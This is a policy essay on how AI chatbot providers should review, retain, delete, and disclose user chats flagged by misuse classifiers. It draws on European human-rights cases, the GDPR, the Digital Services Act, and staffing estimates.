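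The comparison is limited because the case concerned secret surveillance for national security, and many of the people affected had no relationship with the agencies, whereas a provider's users have at least accepted terms that mention monitoring. A company also doesn't need a judge's permission to run a classifier. The idea that applies best is that a provider should justify scanning, reading and keeping a chat separately, because the reason for one step is not enough to justify the next.

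### Review it or delete it

A provider could begin by setting a deadline for the first human review. If a message suggests an attack within days, someone needs to read it within hours. Other flags can wait longer, but not past the date when the provider would otherwise have deleted the chat. If nobody has reviewed the flag by then, the provider should delete the flagged copy and the score.

The deadline works only if deletion is the default. Inspectors who examined the British extremism database in 2012 found that software picked out expired entries, but a person had to confirm each deletion. They also found that in a number of cases the police lacked a strong enough reason to record or keep the information. A provider's software should instead delete each record on its review date unless a person writes down a reason to keep it. The reason has to be specific to the user, such as "He named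 a date and has not explained it." A reason like "may be useful in future" is too general because it could apply to any record.

At each later review, the reviewer should decide again whether to keep the data instead of simply renewing the old decision. The main questions are whether the user has done anything further, whether an investigation or appeal is still open, and whether a shorter note would now be enough. The reviewer can often answer these from the file's summary without reopening the chat. Some events should prompt an earlier review. The British police guidance required one when officers added new information about someone or when the person demanded to see the file, and a provider could use the same events.

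An appeal should go to a different reviewer, who should read the chat before seeing the first reviewer's decision. Otherwise the second reviewer may look for reasons to agree. A log of who opened which file protects users only if somebody reads it. Somebody could check it weekly for employees who open unusually many files or any file not assigned to them.

The controls that Anthropic describes for its most capable models, and those that Microsoft describes for Azure, cover access better than they cover time.

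| Control | Anthropic, business customers | Microsoft, Azure |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a chat | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | When automated review is unsure or unavailable |
| Who can open it | A small group of approved reviewers | Authorised staff on secured computers, with a manager's approval |
| Record of access | A log reviewers cannot alter | None described |
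| Deadline for the first human review | None described | None described |
| Later check on whether the data are needed | None described; deletion after 30 days, with exceptions | None described |
| Chance to respond | None described | Usually, except in severe or repeated cases |

With a 30-day limit, Anthropic has little need for periodic review of most of this data, but it does need one for the safety investigations it exempts from the limit and for consumers' flagged chats. Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs that show when its staff have accessed their data. It could give consumers something similar, such as an entry in their account settings showing the date a reviewer opened a chat.

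### Seventy-one reviewers

Human review takes a lot of staff time. In a hypothetical case where classifiers raise 100,000 flags a month and a reviewer needs six minutes for each, review would take 10,000 hours a month, or about 71 people working 140 hours each.

Later reviews add to this, but how much depends on how many files the provider deletes at the start. Suppose it keeps each remaining file for two years and reviews it after six, 12 and 18 months, again spending six minutes each time. For simplicity, assume that none of these reviews leads to deletion.

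| Task | Reviews a month | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check of every flag | 100,000 | 10,000 | 71 |
| First check if software clears 80,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 14 |
| Later reviews if 5,000 new files a month remain | 15,000 | 1,500 | 11 |
| Later reviews if all 100,000 remain | 300,000 | 30,000 | 214 |

A provider that deletes most flags after the first check can therefore review the rest properly. One that keeps everything would need three times as many people for the later reviews as for the first check, and would probably have reviews like those in Catt's case.

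Handling appeals also costs money. If a person had spent six minutes deciding each of the 398,000 appeals to Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the work would have kept about 47 people busy for those six months. A large AI company can afford that, but a small one may not be able to, which would give it a strong reason to keep less data.

### Leaving the easy cases to software

The second row of the table assumes that another AI model reads the flags first and clears the obvious mistakes. Microsoft's default review already works roughly this way. This saves labour and means that strangers never read most of the chats.

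The arrangement is safer for users if the software can dismiss a flag but cannot confirm one. Marta loses nothing if it wrongly dismisses her flag, but if it wrongly confirms the flag, the provider may keep an accusation against her for years based only on the output of two programs. The second program is also a weak check if the provider built it from the same model as the first, because both may misread fiction in the same way.

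When the software wrongly clears a chat, it can endanger other people, and these errors are hard to find. Suppose that 80 of the 80,000 chats the software clears come from people planning violence. If reviewers check a random sample of 1,000, they will find one such chat on average, and more than a third of the time they will find none. A provider could learn more by testing the software on cases whose answers the provider already knows, such as old confirmed threats and chapters from published thrillers, and counting the errors.

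### More review means more readers

The table doesn't show the loss of privacy from human review, in which a stranger reads every chat that is checked. In *Big Brother Watch*, the court found that people needed the most protection at this stage. Marta might well prefer leaving a forgotten score on a server to having an employee read about her antidepressant in order to clear her name.

This is a good objection to reading every flagged chat, but a provider needs a person to read one only if it wants to keep the record or act against the user. It can delete the record of a minor flag without anyone reading the chat, so nothing remains to count against the user. The provider would lose some evidence of minor violations, which is a reasonable tradeoff for not reading tens of thousands of private conversations.

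When someone has to read a chat, the provider can limit how much they see. A reviewer could start with the flagged passage and a few messages on either side, with the user's name hidden, and read more only if the meaning is unclear. Marta's case shows the risk of stopping too early, since the forty pages of manuscript above the flagged scene cleared her. The reviewer should therefore be free to read further before confirming a flag, but should not have to read everything before dismissing one.

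Microsoft lets some business customers avoid human review if they handle very sensitive data and meet its conditions. It warns them that misuse detection may then be less accurate. A provider could hardly offer every individual user the same choice, because people planning an attack would take it.

### When a user should learn of a flag

Catt discovered the entries about him by asking the police. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people in the EU ask a company for a copy of their data and how long it intends to keep them. Marta could use this right to look for a flag, but she would have to suspect that one existed. The response may also be incomplete. The police withheld a considerable amount of information when Catt first asked, and later found records they had missed.

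Article 22 of the GDPR might help a user banned by software. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Having someone approve whatever the classifier suggests would hardly count as human intervention.

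Losing a chatbot account is probably not significant enough for someone who uses it occasionally, but it quite possibly is for a freelancer whose work depends on it. In Marta's case, the provider took no action against her, and storing a flag alone is unlikely to be a decision of this kind.

The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules, but they don't fit chatbots neatly. When a hosting service, which stores content at users' request, restricts a user's content or account over illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must give the user its reasons and disclose whether it used automated tools to decide. Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also offer a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision and may not let software alone decide complaints. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaints rule.

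On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules as a very large search engine. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU. Breaches can cost a company up to 6 per cent of its global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The new duties apply from January 2027 and mainly concern audits, access to data and risks to society. The designation does not by itself make ChatGPT a hosting service or an online platform.

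A stored chat history looks much like hosting, so the duty to give reasons for a ban may well apply to chatbots already. The complaints rule is harder to apply to private chats, since the provider doesn't publish them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the company. In any case, both duties apply only once the provider imposes a restriction, so neither would require it to tell Marta about a flag that didn't lead to one.

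A provider could voluntarily tell a user that her data was flagged and reviewed, but a message saying "we suspected you of planning a massacre, but a reviewer has cleared you" might frighten people more than it helped them. Telling users at once about every flag would also let attackers test which wording sets off the classifier. Users who want to know about dismissed flags could find them in their account settings some weeks later, listed with the category and result but not the triggering phrase. The provider should directly notify users it has banned, or whose files it intends to keep, and tell them how to appeal.

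The provider should sometimes delay notifying the user. If it has just referred someone to the police, a notice could lead that person to destroy evidence or act sooner. The same is true while it is tracing a group of linked accounts. The provider should record the reason for the delay, have someone outside the investigation approve it, and send the notice on a set date unless that person extends the delay. An ordinary spam ban would not justify a delay, because the user will discover the ban at the next login attempt.

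The judges in *Big Brother Watch* accepted an alternative to notifying everyone whose messages the services had intercepted: anyone who suspects interception can complain to an independent body without first having to prove it. That body must give reasons, and its decisions, including orders to destroy data, must be binding. A provider that delays notice for months could similarly let users complain to an outside body with access to the files. That body could check a user's record and order deletion without revealing whether an investigation was under way.

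### Supervision from outside

In 2015, three years after its report on the extremism database, the police inspectorate found that London's Metropolitan Police, by then responsible for monitoring domestic extremism, kept all the information on its systems indefinitely and had no process for reviewing it. National guidance and inspectors' earlier criticism of the database had not been enough to prevent this. Judge Koskelo, in a separate opinion in Catt's case, endorsed his argument that a system is inadequate if it depends on whistleblowers, lawsuits and the press to hold it to account. The judgment did not settle the matter quickly either, and the UK Government's 2024–2025 report, *Responding to human rights judgments*, still covers *Catt*, along with *S. and Marper*, in its chapter on implementation.

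AI companies have less outside supervision than the police had. In the EU, data-protection regulators can inspect a provider's records and order it to delete data, but they usually act on complaints, and people rarely complain about flags they don't know about. Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI will have to pay for a yearly independent audit of ChatGPT. The act requires OpenAI to assess risks to users' privacy, so an auditor could ask how it handles flagged chats, but the act doesn't require the auditor to ask.

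The Canadian investigation of OpenAI offers a more practical model. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the regulators accepted the company's promises and also required quarterly reports with supporting evidence until OpenAI has kept every promise. The promises cover training data and how ChatGPT handles personal information, but a regulator could ask for similar reports on misuse monitoring.

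The most revealing figures would be the age of the oldest unread flag, the share of files that reviewers delete at each periodic review, and how often a second reviewer overturns the first. If periodic reviews rarely lead to deletion, the provider is probably renewing files automatically. No scheduled review led directly to the deletion of any of Catt's entries, and a supervisor who had asked for the deletion rate across the whole database could have noticed the problem years before Catt went to court.

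A supervisor also has to read some files, because it cannot judge the quality of the recorded reasons from statistics. Reading a few hundred files each quarter, chosen at random and with names removed, would expose far fewer people than the provider's own reviews do. The provider should not choose the sample. It can show the supervisor the thresholds and detection methods that it keeps from the public, so the need to keep them secret is a poor reason to refuse an inspection.
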